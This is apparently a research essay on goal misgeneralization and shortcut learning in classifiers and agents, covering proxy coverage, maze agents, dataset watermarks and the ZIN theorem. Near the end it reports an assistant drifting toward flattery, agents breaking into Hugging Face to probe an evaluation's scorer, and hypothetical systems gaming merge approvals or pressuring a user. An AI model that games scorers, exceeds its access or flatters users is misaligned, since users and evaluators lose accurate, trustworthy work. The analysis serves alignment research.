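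The EVaLS method starts with an ordinary trained model and splits a set of held-out images in two. From one half, it picks equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images in each class and retrains the model's last layer on them. Like JTT's mistakes, the high-loss images tend to be ones where the shortcuts fail, so this mixture should be better balanced than the original data. EVaLS then uses EIIL to sort the other half into environments, and keeps the settings that do best in the worst environment.

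DFR, the comparison method, retrained the last layer on images balanced by style. The table gives worst-group accuracy, where the groups account for both style and colour.

| How often colour agrees with the label | Ordinary training | DFR with style labels | EVaLS without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 68.3% | 70.7% | 73.0% |
| 90% | 50.6% | 60.2% | 67.1% |
| 95% | 36.8% | 42.7% | 51.2% |

Balancing by style helped at every level, but with colour at 95%, DFR scored about 35 points lower than it did with labels for both cues. So most of the possible improvement depended on the cue the designer had not named. EVaLS did better because it responds to whatever makes the model fail, which can include colour.

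The improvement is modest, however. There were only three runs at each level, and at 85% the difference between EVaLS and DFR is smaller than the variation between runs. A worst-group accuracy of 51% is about what guessing would achieve on a two-class task. With colour at 95%, average accuracy was 77.5% for EVaLS, compared with 95.4% for ordinary training.

### Adding up the evidence

Alavi explains the trade-off mathematically. In his model, each example contains a core cue and several shortcuts, which are independent of one another once the label is known. A shortcut is covered if the training edits set it at random in every example, so it no longer carries information about the label. Reweighting by a shortcut has the same effect on these data, provided the model does not memorise them.

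Suppose a cue agrees with the label with probability $u$. The odds that it is right are $u/(1-u)$, so a cue that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. For independent cues, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, which means that their logarithms add up. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, learns exactly these log-odds when it has unlimited data. A group here consists of the examples in which the core cue is right and a particular set of shortcuts misleads. Its margin is

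$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{agreeing}}}s_j-\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered,}\\ \text{misleading}}}s_j,\qquad s=\ln\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The classifier gets the group right exactly when the margin is above zero. Covered shortcuts have a weight of zero, so they add nothing to the sum.

In UrbanCars, for example, the background and the object each predict the label correctly 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.94 each. Suppose the shape of the car predicts it correctly 90% of the time, for log-odds of 2.20.

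| What misleads | Margin with nothing covered | Margin with the background covered | Margin with both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Background only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Object only | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

When only the object misleads, the background cancels it out and the car's shape determines the classifier's answer. Covering the background lets the object outweigh the car's shape, so the margin falls to −0.75 and the classifier gets these pictures wrong. When both cues mislead, covering the background raises the margin from −3.69 to −0.75, but the classifier still gets the pictures wrong.

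The weight on the object is 2.94 before and after covering the background, so in this model the reliance on the object was there from the start and the background was masking it. Li and colleagues instead describe the growing object gap as increased reliance on the object. The gap alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Reliance on the remaining cue can also actually increase. If the background and the object always appeared together, ordinary training could split a total weight of 2.94 between them. After the designer covered the background, the object would carry all of that weight. When both cues misled, the margin would be −0.75 both before and after the change, so covering the background would not help. Alavi's model excludes this case because it treats the shortcuts as independent.

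In the worked example, the overall effect on behaviour is larger than the change in one group suggests. With nothing covered, the car's shape decides the answer whenever the background and object disagree. With the background covered, the object outweighs the shape in every picture, so the classifier's answers depend on the object alone, and its accuracy on pictures distributed as in training falls from 98.8% to 95%. Covering the object as well lowers accuracy to 90%, but the classifier then uses only the car's shape. Removing just one of the two known shortcuts therefore makes the classifier depend less on the intended feature than removing neither.

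### How much coverage is enough

Covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model. The worst group is the one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, and its margin is

$$M_{\min}=s_{\text{core}}-\sum_{\text{uncovered}}s_j$$

Covering a shortcut removes a positive number from the sum, so this margin can only rise. But worst-group accuracy may stay at zero for a while, as it does when the designer covers only the background in UrbanCars.

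Other groups have no such protection. Covering a shortcut that agrees with the label reduces a group's margin by that shortcut's log-odds. If the margin was positive but no larger than this amount, the model starts to misclassify the group. In the example, covering the background reduced the margin of the group in which only the object misleads by 2.94, from a starting value of 2.20.

These pictures can matter more in practice than the worst group does. In the UrbanCars training mix, both cues mislead in 0.25% of pictures, and only the object misleads in 4.75%. Covering the background therefore raises the error rate from 0.25% to 5% among pictures in which the car's shape is a correct guide. If conditions after deployment resemble training, errors on such pictures increase twentyfold, even though the worst group's margin has improved.

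A designer may not need to cover every shortcut, because every group is classified correctly once the core feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time, which gives it log-odds of 2.20, and three shortcuts are right 95%, 80% and 60% of the time, with log-odds of 2.94, 1.39 and 0.41. With nothing covered, the worst group's margin is −2.54. Covering the 95% shortcut leaves a shortcut total of 1.79, which is below 2.20, so every group is classified correctly. Covering the other two instead leaves 2.94, and the worst group still fails.

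A designer who finds the strongest proxy may be able to ignore several weaker ones, including some that nobody has noticed. But it is hard to know when to stop looking, because the combined strength of the remaining proxies includes the unnoticed ones. Even weak cues can add up. Six independent cues that are each right only 60% of the time have combined log-odds of 2.43, compared with 2.20 for a core feature that is right 90% of the time. When all six mislead, which would happen in about 0.4% of training examples, they would outweigh the core feature. A designer looking for one strong shortcut could easily miss this.

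The log-odds version assumes that the core cue is sometimes wrong in training. If it were always right, its log-odds would be infinite and no imperfect shortcut could outweigh it. But a shortcut can also be right in every training example, and networks often rely on such shortcuts. Alavi therefore analyses the linear classifier that separates the two classes by the widest margin, which gradient descent approaches when it can fit the data perfectly. The same addition rule applies, except that $s$ is now the square of the cue's numerical size in the input. Each cue's influence then depends on its prominence, since all the uncovered cues are equally reliable.

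### Tests on deep networks

Simulations in the preprint closely match the formula, but that mostly confirms the algebra. Deep networks are a harder test because they learn their own features. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with four added shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on similar pictures but 0% in the worst group. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the limit of about 73% achievable from the animals alone.

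Alavi trained networks with every combination of the four shortcuts covered. Each time he covered one more, the margin of the worst group rose, as the theory predicts, but other groups often did worse. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and an uncovered one pointed to the wrong label. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

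One prediction failed. Covering another shortcut should not turn right answers into wrong ones in groups where every misleading shortcut is already covered, but accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this to photographs in which the animal is hard to recognise, which the network had been getting right only because of the shortcuts.

A larger version of the experiment used eight kinds of shortcut and covered four of them. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on groups in which only uncovered shortcuts misled the network. Of these 15 groups, accuracy fell significantly in 11 and rose significantly in none. Removing some shortcuts therefore does not appear to have taught the network to ignore shortcuts in general, which should have made it more robust to the other four as well.

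The results were much milder with real photographs of birds. Alavi pasted birds onto backgrounds that matched their type 95% of the time and added a watermark that matched 90% of the time, the same figures as in the imaginary archive example. The network had already learned general visual features from a large photo collection.

| What the edits covered | Accuracy when only the background misled | Accuracy when only the watermark misled | Worst-group accuracy |
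|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not a weak point | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not a weak point | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering the background lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when only the watermark was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy by almost 27 points. A designer who had never noticed the watermark would still have benefited greatly from removing the background cue. This network recognised the birds easily, so the watermark could rarely outweigh them. In the cat and dog experiment, by contrast, the core feature was weaker than every shortcut.

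The experiments also edited every training picture, which is more than many designers do. When Alavi edited only half of the examples in his simulations, the covered shortcuts kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Keeping the original pictures and adding one edited copy of each may therefore do less harm to the other groups, but it also removes less of the named proxy.

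Group labels may not always be necessary for handling both cues. In Alavi's version of UrbanCars, the newer method ShortcutProbe left gaps of only about 3 points without using them. However, it retrains the last layer on held-out pictures, which the data set's builders had already balanced so that neither cue predicts the label.

*Peel, Don't Whack* is a single-author preprint whose author discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design the experiments and write the code. The addition rule is short enough to check by hand, so this matters less for the theory than for the experiments, where independent replication would help. The preprint's results on coverage don't depend on its proposed search procedure for finding shortcuts or on its analysis of faulty edits.

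### From shortcuts to goals

All the experiments above use models that choose between given answers, mostly about images. An agent chooses a series of actions, and its goal may not be a weighted sum of cues. The guarantee that the worst case never gets worse is probably the result that transfers least well to agents, because it depends on such a weighted sum and on the shortcuts being independent. It also treats all errors as equally bad, but for an agent, a rare failure can be far more serious than a common one.

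The masking effect needs weaker assumptions, only that two proxies sometimes favour different behaviour and that one of them has been supporting the right behaviour. Suppose human raters reward an assistant for accurate answers but also tend to prefer long answers and answers that agree with the user. The developers notice that the assistant pads its answers and rebalance the training data so that length no longer predicts the rating.

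Before the change, the assistant might have corrected a mistaken user because a correction was both accurate and long, and the combined reward for these outweighed the reward for agreeing. Without the reward for length, agreement might outweigh accuracy, even if the reward for agreement stayed the same. The assistant would then pad less and flatter more, and a test for padding would show only the improvement.

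CoinRun is closer to the case where every cue is perfectly reliable. If the designers had suspected only the wall and removed it from some levels, running right would still have worked every time. Moving the coin made both proxies unreliable at once.

The effect of the remaining proxies on an agent would then depend on how strongly training favours the intended goal over all of them combined. The bird photographs suggest that training can favour the intended feature when it is easy to learn. Training may be less likely to favour a goal such as honesty if what raters approve of is easier to learn than what is true. A direct test would need a game with two proxies that designers can vary separately. Researchers could train some agents with only the first proxy broken and others with both broken, then see what each agent pursues when the second proxy conflicts with the intended goal.

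## Whether capable systems learn goals that nobody anticipated

Premise 3, that a capable system's goal may rest on a feature nobody specified, combines three claims of increasing strength. The first is that trained systems sometimes pursue proxies. The second is that some of these proxies surprise the designers. The third is that nobody could have described certain proxies in advance, even by looking for them. The argument needs only the second claim. A longer list of proxies could have included one that the designers overlooked, but if the third claim is true, they also need a remedy that works without a list.

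### Proxies that researchers planted

Besides the CoinRun agent, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. In a second maze experiment, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so position could not serve as a proxy. The researchers then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training levels are consistent with either goal.

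In a third game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one of the keys it had collected. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

Hubinger suggested the fixed cheese in 2020 and Barnett suggested the keys in 2019, both on the AI Alignment Forum, an online discussion site. In the colour test, the researchers deliberately created the ambiguity but didn't determine how the agent would resolve it. Like CoinRun, these experiments therefore don't show that a wrong goal is hard to foresee. If anything, they are slight evidence of the opposite, since Hubinger and Barnett had worked out from a description of the game what an agent might learn.

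Even so, some details were unexpected. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a small region near the corner, the corner became an unreliable guide, but the mouse kept using it until the region was quite large. The key-collecting agent sometimes spent the rest of a level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which was displayed at the top of the screen.

Shah and colleagues got the language model Gopher to learn a proxy without further training. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which it had to work out an expression such as *j* + *o* − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. When a user then asked for 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was before giving the answer. It had learned to ask at least one question, even though the instructions told it to answer once it had all the values.

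They also report a case in which nobody planted the proxy. Another team had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. The agent often had a partner bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It received its own past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to stop. This is better evidence for premise 3 than the mazes are, because the proxy came from an ordinary attempt to make the agent learn from others. But someone thought to build a misleading bot, so the proxy can't have been very hard to describe.

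Shah and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of the features held fixed in training cause a wrong goal when they vary later. This estimate would bear on premise 3 more directly than another demonstration, because it would include features the researchers had not picked for their effect.

### A thousand runs of one maze

The choice between the yellow gem and the red line seems to show that agents generalise by colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training over 1,000 agents in a smaller maze, where each run took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours.

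The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most went for the yellow gem over the red line, as before. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many went for the line.

The explanation is that the agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid alone. A green line on a black background does not appear in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red sees only the gem. An agent that relies on green sees both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these are the agents that chose the line.

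To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choices between the lines explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship, so something else was probably also involved.

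The natural description of these agents, that they liked yellow, was wrong in a way that matters for testing. A designer who wanted agents to seek lines and tested them only with a green line and a yellow gem could have concluded that many of them had learned the shape.

The remedy might still have worked. If the designers had given the line a random colour in every training level, no single grid would have been enough to find it, whether or not they had thought about grids. A proxy can have surprising details and still belong to a category as broad as "colour".

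Rare outcomes are harder to guard against. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently. Studying a typical run would not have revealed this, and nobody can train a frontier model 512 times to find such exceptions. However, the mazes were very simple, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that agents trained on more varied images might develop a real preference for colour or shape.

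### Predictions made in advance

Predictions recorded in advance help show whether a learned goal was unanticipated. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, posted in March 2023, examined one of the mouse networks from the cheese experiments, which had trained with the cheese at a random spot in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. Before the results came out, TurnTrout described the training in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* and asked readers what the mouse would do when the cheese was elsewhere in the maze.

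The interesting mazes have a fork where one path leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the corner or few steps from the fork, and apparently also when the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was short. In a follow-up analysis, Peli, a member of the same team, found that these three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese.

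Several readers had broadly predicted that the mouse would head for the top right but turn aside for cheese that was close enough. One gave a 90% probability to the strongest factor, the distance between the cheese and the corner, and 70% or more to each of the other two. That reader also doubted that a fork near the corner would make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese. The researchers had expected this effect, but in their first analysis they found the opposite, and Peli later concluded that this finding was a statistical artifact.

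Other predictions did less well. One reader expected a sharp cut-off, perhaps at five squares from the cheese, but Peli found that distance had a smooth effect. Readers gave probabilities from 0.5% to 80% that the network would turn out to have a single goal that it planned towards. The researchers had looked for two goals, getting the cheese and reaching the corner, and treated mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that this had been a mistake and that the mouse's goals were richer than a combination of the two.

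They had correctly predicted the effect of straight-line distance, even though an agent that simply maximised its reward would respond only to the number of steps. But the evidence for this effect is the weakest of the three. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy.

These forecasts suggest that people can often guess the proxy once someone tells them what will change. TurnTrout's readers knew that the cheese had always been at the top right, and they learned from the question that it would move. Premise 3 is about the harder case in which nobody has thought of the change.

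### A watermark in a much-studied data set

ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, is a better test of what people overlook, because researchers had used it intensively for about a decade. Many of its training pictures of cardboard boxes have a faint watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or someone who works there. None of the pictures of cardboard boxes in the validation set have it.

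When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The drop seemed to depend on the watermark's presence rather than its wording.

The 26.7-point fall in accuracy probably overstates the shortcut's effect. The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, a large increase but much smaller than the loss of accuracy. Some of the loss may have come from having writing across the middle of each picture. The results on real cartons are clearer evidence of the shortcut, because covering part of a carton should not make it easier to recognise. ResNet-50 recognised 48% of them without the watermark and 88% with it.

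Others seem to have noticed the watermark before Li and colleagues, who present it as their discovery. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) credits an earlier audit with finding that another network, VGG16, used the watermark to recognise cartons. The audit used a method called SpRAy, which maps the pixels that mattered for each prediction and groups similar maps for a person to inspect. Many carton pictures also have a web address or date in the bottom-right corner, but networks were unlikely to use these because the usual preparation crops off the edges. Someone who looked only at the pictures could easily have worried about these marks instead of the watermark.

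Audits of this kind leave gaps. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) used an extended version of SpRAy to score ImageNet classes by how likely they were to contain a shortcut, then checked 103 of the 1,000 classes by hand. A high score was a good sign of a shortcut, but a low score did not rule one out. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reported a watermark shortcut in the "safe" class and found that the network used the same internal filters for several classes. The watermark helped the network recognise safes, but it was usually not needed.

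The carton watermark is strong evidence that proxies can surprise capable people working on familiar data. It is easy to describe, and anyone who had checked whether images in some classes had more writing on them than others would have found it. But people had no particular reason to check for writing on carton images, among everything else that might distinguish a thousand classes.

### Features that people cannot see

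Some predictive features are harder to put into words. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that an existing network misclassified them, then relabelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. A network trained on it nonetheless did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The faint patterns introduced by the alterations must therefore also help classify ordinary photographs, although nobody can see or describe them.

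In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. They tested several likely explanations, such as differences in body mass and disease, and none accounted for the networks' accuracy. But a designer can sometimes name a proxy without being able to describe the cue that reveals it. A hospital that records patients' race and suspects that it matters can reweight its X-rays by race without knowing which pixels reveal it.

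Both experiments show that information people cannot see is available to a network, so a goal could depend on such information. Neither experiment involves a goal, however, so they don't show that any goal does.

Subliminal learning in language models comes closer to an example of a goal that nobody anticipated. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats while it continued sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically chose the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and researchers have also produced it in two smaller models whose weights are public.

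No one could have detected the preference for cats by reading the numbers, and it is hard to think of a group label or an edit that would have helped. But the trait was easy to describe, and the researchers had introduced it themselves. A favourite animal is also barely a goal, since the student did not act on it. The effect may be narrower than it first seemed, because the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

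So far there is good evidence that networks can use cues nobody can describe, but little that they learn goals nobody could have described. The nearest example may be the agents that found yellow lines through a single colour grid, because people have no conscious access to separate colour channels. But two researchers worked out a description even in that case, after enough experiments.

### From a feature to a goal

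Someone who accepts the evidence about watermarks can still object that a classifier's feature is not a goal. ResNet-50 does not seek out watermarks or act to produce them. Getting from learned features to learned goals requires an argument, which depends on what counts as having a goal.

Langosco and colleagues propose a test that compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a system takes through its environment. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward $R$. The other treats it as a device $d$, a fixed rule with no aim:

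$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities, or how plausible each reward or device is before anyone sees the path. A system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

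Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid world. For a system that went to the place where its target used to be, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Lower values mean a better fit, so the agent explanation fits much better. For a system that got stuck when its starting point moved, the figures were 72 and 69, which slightly favours the device explanation. The test separates the two kinds of failure well here, but Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that sensible priors over goals are hard to choose.

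Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers classifiers, but for their own examples they require the system to do nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task other than the intended one. ResNet-50 used the watermark as one cue among many, and by that standard it did not have the goal of labelling watermarked pictures as cartons. A classifier with that goal would do so nearly every time, whereas ResNet-50 gave "carton" an average probability below 8%.

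A feature becomes part of a goal when it determines what the system steers towards. In the yellow-line mazes, the mouse walked up to the wrong object because it used the colour grid to recognise its target, the same kind of shortcut that misleads a classifier. A warehouse robot that fetches cartons could make a similar mistake if it had learned to recognise them by their watermarks. If it used the watermarks only to navigate, removing them might leave it lost but still looking for cartons.

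So evidence from classifiers is relevant to premise 3 when an agent has to recognise success from features it has learned. This is likely to be common for language-model agents, whose tasks include being helpful and writing good code. But this doesn't establish how often the agent's idea of success depends on a shortcut rather than the intended feature.

### Whether more capable systems do better

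More capable models may also represent the intended goal better, in which case premise 3 would matter less as systems improve. Tests with the ImageNet watermark offer some support for this. Overlaying the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points, but the best of the large pretrained models that Li and colleagues tested lost only 3.1 points, though all of them lost some accuracy.

The table compares, in percentage points, the overall loss with the gain on cartons, which is how much more often a model recognised real cartons once they had the watermark. RegNet is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, and ViT is a vision transformer, a newer design.

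| Model | Training images | Overall loss | Gain on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet only | 26.7 | 40 |
| Large RegNet | ImageNet only | 14.1 | 32 |
| Large RegNet | ImageNet and a billion others | 6.5 | 18 |
| ViT, base size | ImageNet only | 8.7 | 34 |
| ViT, base size (two versions) | ImageNet and web images | 6.5–7.9 | 16–24 |
| ViT, large size | ImageNet only | 6.2 | 34 |
| ViT, huge size | ImageNet only | 3.5 | 30 |
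| ViT, huge size | ImageNet and 3.6 billion others | 3.1 | 18 |

The largest model did almost as well on overall loss when trained only on ImageNet as when pretrained on billions of images. But the gain on cartons was smaller for models with additional training images, at between 16 and 24 points. Among the transformers trained only on ImageNet, the gain barely fell as the models grew, from 34 points to 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so each picture is worth two points and small differences mean little.

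The gain on cartons measures the shortcut more directly, so size alone seems to have done little to remove it. More varied data roughly halved the gain, probably because the additional pictures included many cartons without watermarks. But more data can also introduce the shortcut. CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons without any ImageNet training, and Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in web collections used to train it.

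There is less evidence for agents. A reader of Peli's analysis predicted that as maze-solving agents improve, "it wants the cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description of what they do. That is plausible when the cheese moves around during training, as it did for this mouse, because better search then earns more reward. But if the cheese is always in the corner, going to the corner already earns the full reward, and a more capable mouse gets nothing extra for pursuing the cheese itself.

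A system could also understand the intended goal without pursuing it. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that has learned to book restaurants for its user. It knows that she now prefers video calls, but it still books restaurants and tries to persuade her to go. The example is hypothetical, but the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres had a simple version of the same problem, since it had evidence of its mistake and did not act on it. Greater capability would help if training ties the system's goal to its better understanding of what was intended. Otherwise, it might only make the system better at pursuing the proxy.

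In language models, it is often hard to tell whether unwanted behaviour reflects a misgeneralized goal. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations. They would call the first "goal misgeneralization", because correct feedback fit more than one goal, and the second specification gaming, because the feedback itself was wrong.

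The same difficulty arises with recent agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. If their training had rewarded high scores however the agents got them, it would have favoured an interest in the scorer, and this would be specification gaming. The interest could also have been a means to completing the assigned task, as keys are a means to opening chests. Calling it goal misgeneralization would require evidence that training had rewarded only legitimate work and that the agents pursued the scorer even when doing so did not help with the task.

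Even with that evidence, it would be a poor example of a goal that nobody anticipated. Shah and colleagues had already described, in 2022, a hypothetical coding system whose goal was to get people to click "merge" on its work, regardless of what the work was like.

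## Why training data alone cannot identify the proxy

Developers may be unable to list every proxy, and premise 4 says that nothing else in development reliably supplies the missing specification. An algorithm that could find the missing proxies in the training data would undercut that premise. JTT, LfF and EIIL all attempt something like this, often with success. But *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can do it in every case using only inputs and labels, because the same data can come from two processes with different proxies.

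### One data set, two possible worlds

The example has a binary label and two binary features, neither of which always matches the label. In the image version, the features are the shape and colour of a handwritten digit.

In the shape world, shape is the core feature and matches the label in 75% of pictures from any source. Colour is the shortcut, and it matches the label in 80% of pictures from one source and 90% from another, so it matches in 85% of an equal mixture.

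In the colour world, colour is the core feature and matches the label in 85% of pictures from each source. Shape is now the shortcut and matches the label in 80% of pictures from one source and 70% from the other, or 75% of the mixture.

In both worlds, the two features are independent once the label is known, so their probabilities multiply.

| What matches the label | Shape world | Colour world | Share of the mixture |
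|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

The mixture is identical in the two worlds, so a training method that uses only inputs and labels will learn the same classifier in both, apart from chance variation. Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. Labelling more pictures in which shape and colour conflict doesn't help either, because the label matches colour in about 65% of them in both worlds. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same symmetry as a problem for algorithms that choose which examples people should label.

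The cost appears after deployment. Suppose the shortcut then matches the label only 10% of the time, and let $q$ be the share of conflicts in which the classifier follows shape. When shape and colour agree, it follows both. In the shape world, both features are right in 7.5% of pictures, shape alone in 67.5% and colour alone in 2.5%. Adding up the correct answers, and doing the same for the colour world, gives

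$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{shape world}}=0.10+0.65q,\qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{colour world}}=0.85-0.75q$$

Always following shape scores 75% in the shape world and 10% in the colour world. Always following colour scores 10% in the shape world and 85% in the colour world. Tossing a coin whenever shape and colour conflict scores 42.5% and 47.5%, which is worse than guessing in both worlds.

### The same test with coloured digits

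Lin and colleagues built both worlds from pictures of digits. In the test pictures, the shortcut matched the label 10% of the time. They compared ordinary training, LfF and EIIL with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which penalizes a model for using features whose relation to the label differs between environments. Only IRM received the true environments, meaning the source of each picture. The last two columns show estimates of $q$, calculated from the test scores with the formulas above.

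| Method | Accuracy, shape world | Accuracy, colour world | Estimated $q$, shape world | Estimated $q$, colour world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% | 7% | 7% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% | 17% | 14% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 88% | 90% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 87% | 0% |

The three methods without environments seem to have learned nearly the same rule in both worlds. EIIL followed shape each time, which was right in one world and badly wrong in the colour world. It assumes that an ordinary model relies on the shortcut, but in the colour world that model relied on colour, which was not the shortcut there.

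Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learned a different rule depending on the world. Keeping the sources separate makes the two features easy to tell apart, because only one of them matches the label equally often in both sources.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem extends the example to any such mixture. Lin and colleagues define the stable features as the direct causes of the label. They assume that these features and some independent noise determine the label, that the inputs preserve all the information in the features, and that nobody has recorded which environment each example came from. For any data-generating process that meets these assumptions, they show how to construct another that produces the same inputs and labels but makes a formerly spurious feature a cause of the label.

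The proof uses the fact that probability alone doesn't fix the order of causes. For two features $a$ and $b$ and a label $y$,

$$P(a,b,y)=P(a)\,P(y\mid a)\,P(b\mid a,y)=P(b)\,P(y\mid b)\,P(a\mid b,y)$$

The middle expression describes a process that draws $a$ first, then the label with probabilities that depend on $a$, and finally $b$. The expression on the right swaps the roles of $a$ and $b$. Both processes produce the same data. If there are several stable features, the proof exchanges one of them for the spurious features.

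The theorem rules out a guarantee from inputs and labels alone, so a method that succeeds must be drawing on something else. The two processes can fit the same data and still differ in plausibility. A world in which grass causes the label "cow" fits the photographs, but anyone who knows that the labellers were looking at the animal can dismiss it. A method can also make the right assumption without proof, as EIIL did in the shape world.

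### Dates, places and other clues

The additional information can be quite ordinary, such as the time or place of each example. Lin and colleagues propose a method called ZIN that uses this information to divide the data into groups. It searches for a division in which the relation between the model's current features and the label varies as much as possible, and trains the model to use features that stay reliable across the groups.

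The additional information must meet two conditions. First, it must add nothing about the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, it must allow a division of the data across which that feature's relation to the label changes. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, ZIN succeeds if both conditions hold and fails if either does not. Information calculated from the labels violates the first condition, as do the independent weights that EIIL gives to individual examples.

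In one test, models had to recognise smiling in celebrity photographs, with gender as the shortcut. Ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst test condition. ZIN did no better with one additional annotation, but it reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. The annotations included age and eyeglasses but not gender. IRM, which did receive gender, scored 75.0%. So a designer can reduce a model's reliance on a proxy without naming it, given enough other information that varies with the proxy.

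Choosing the information still takes some knowledge of the task. When ZIN classified land cover from satellite data, it scored 66.1% on a new continent using location and 62.5% using climate, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. Lin and colleagues attribute climate's lower score to climate being informative about land cover itself, which breaks the first condition.

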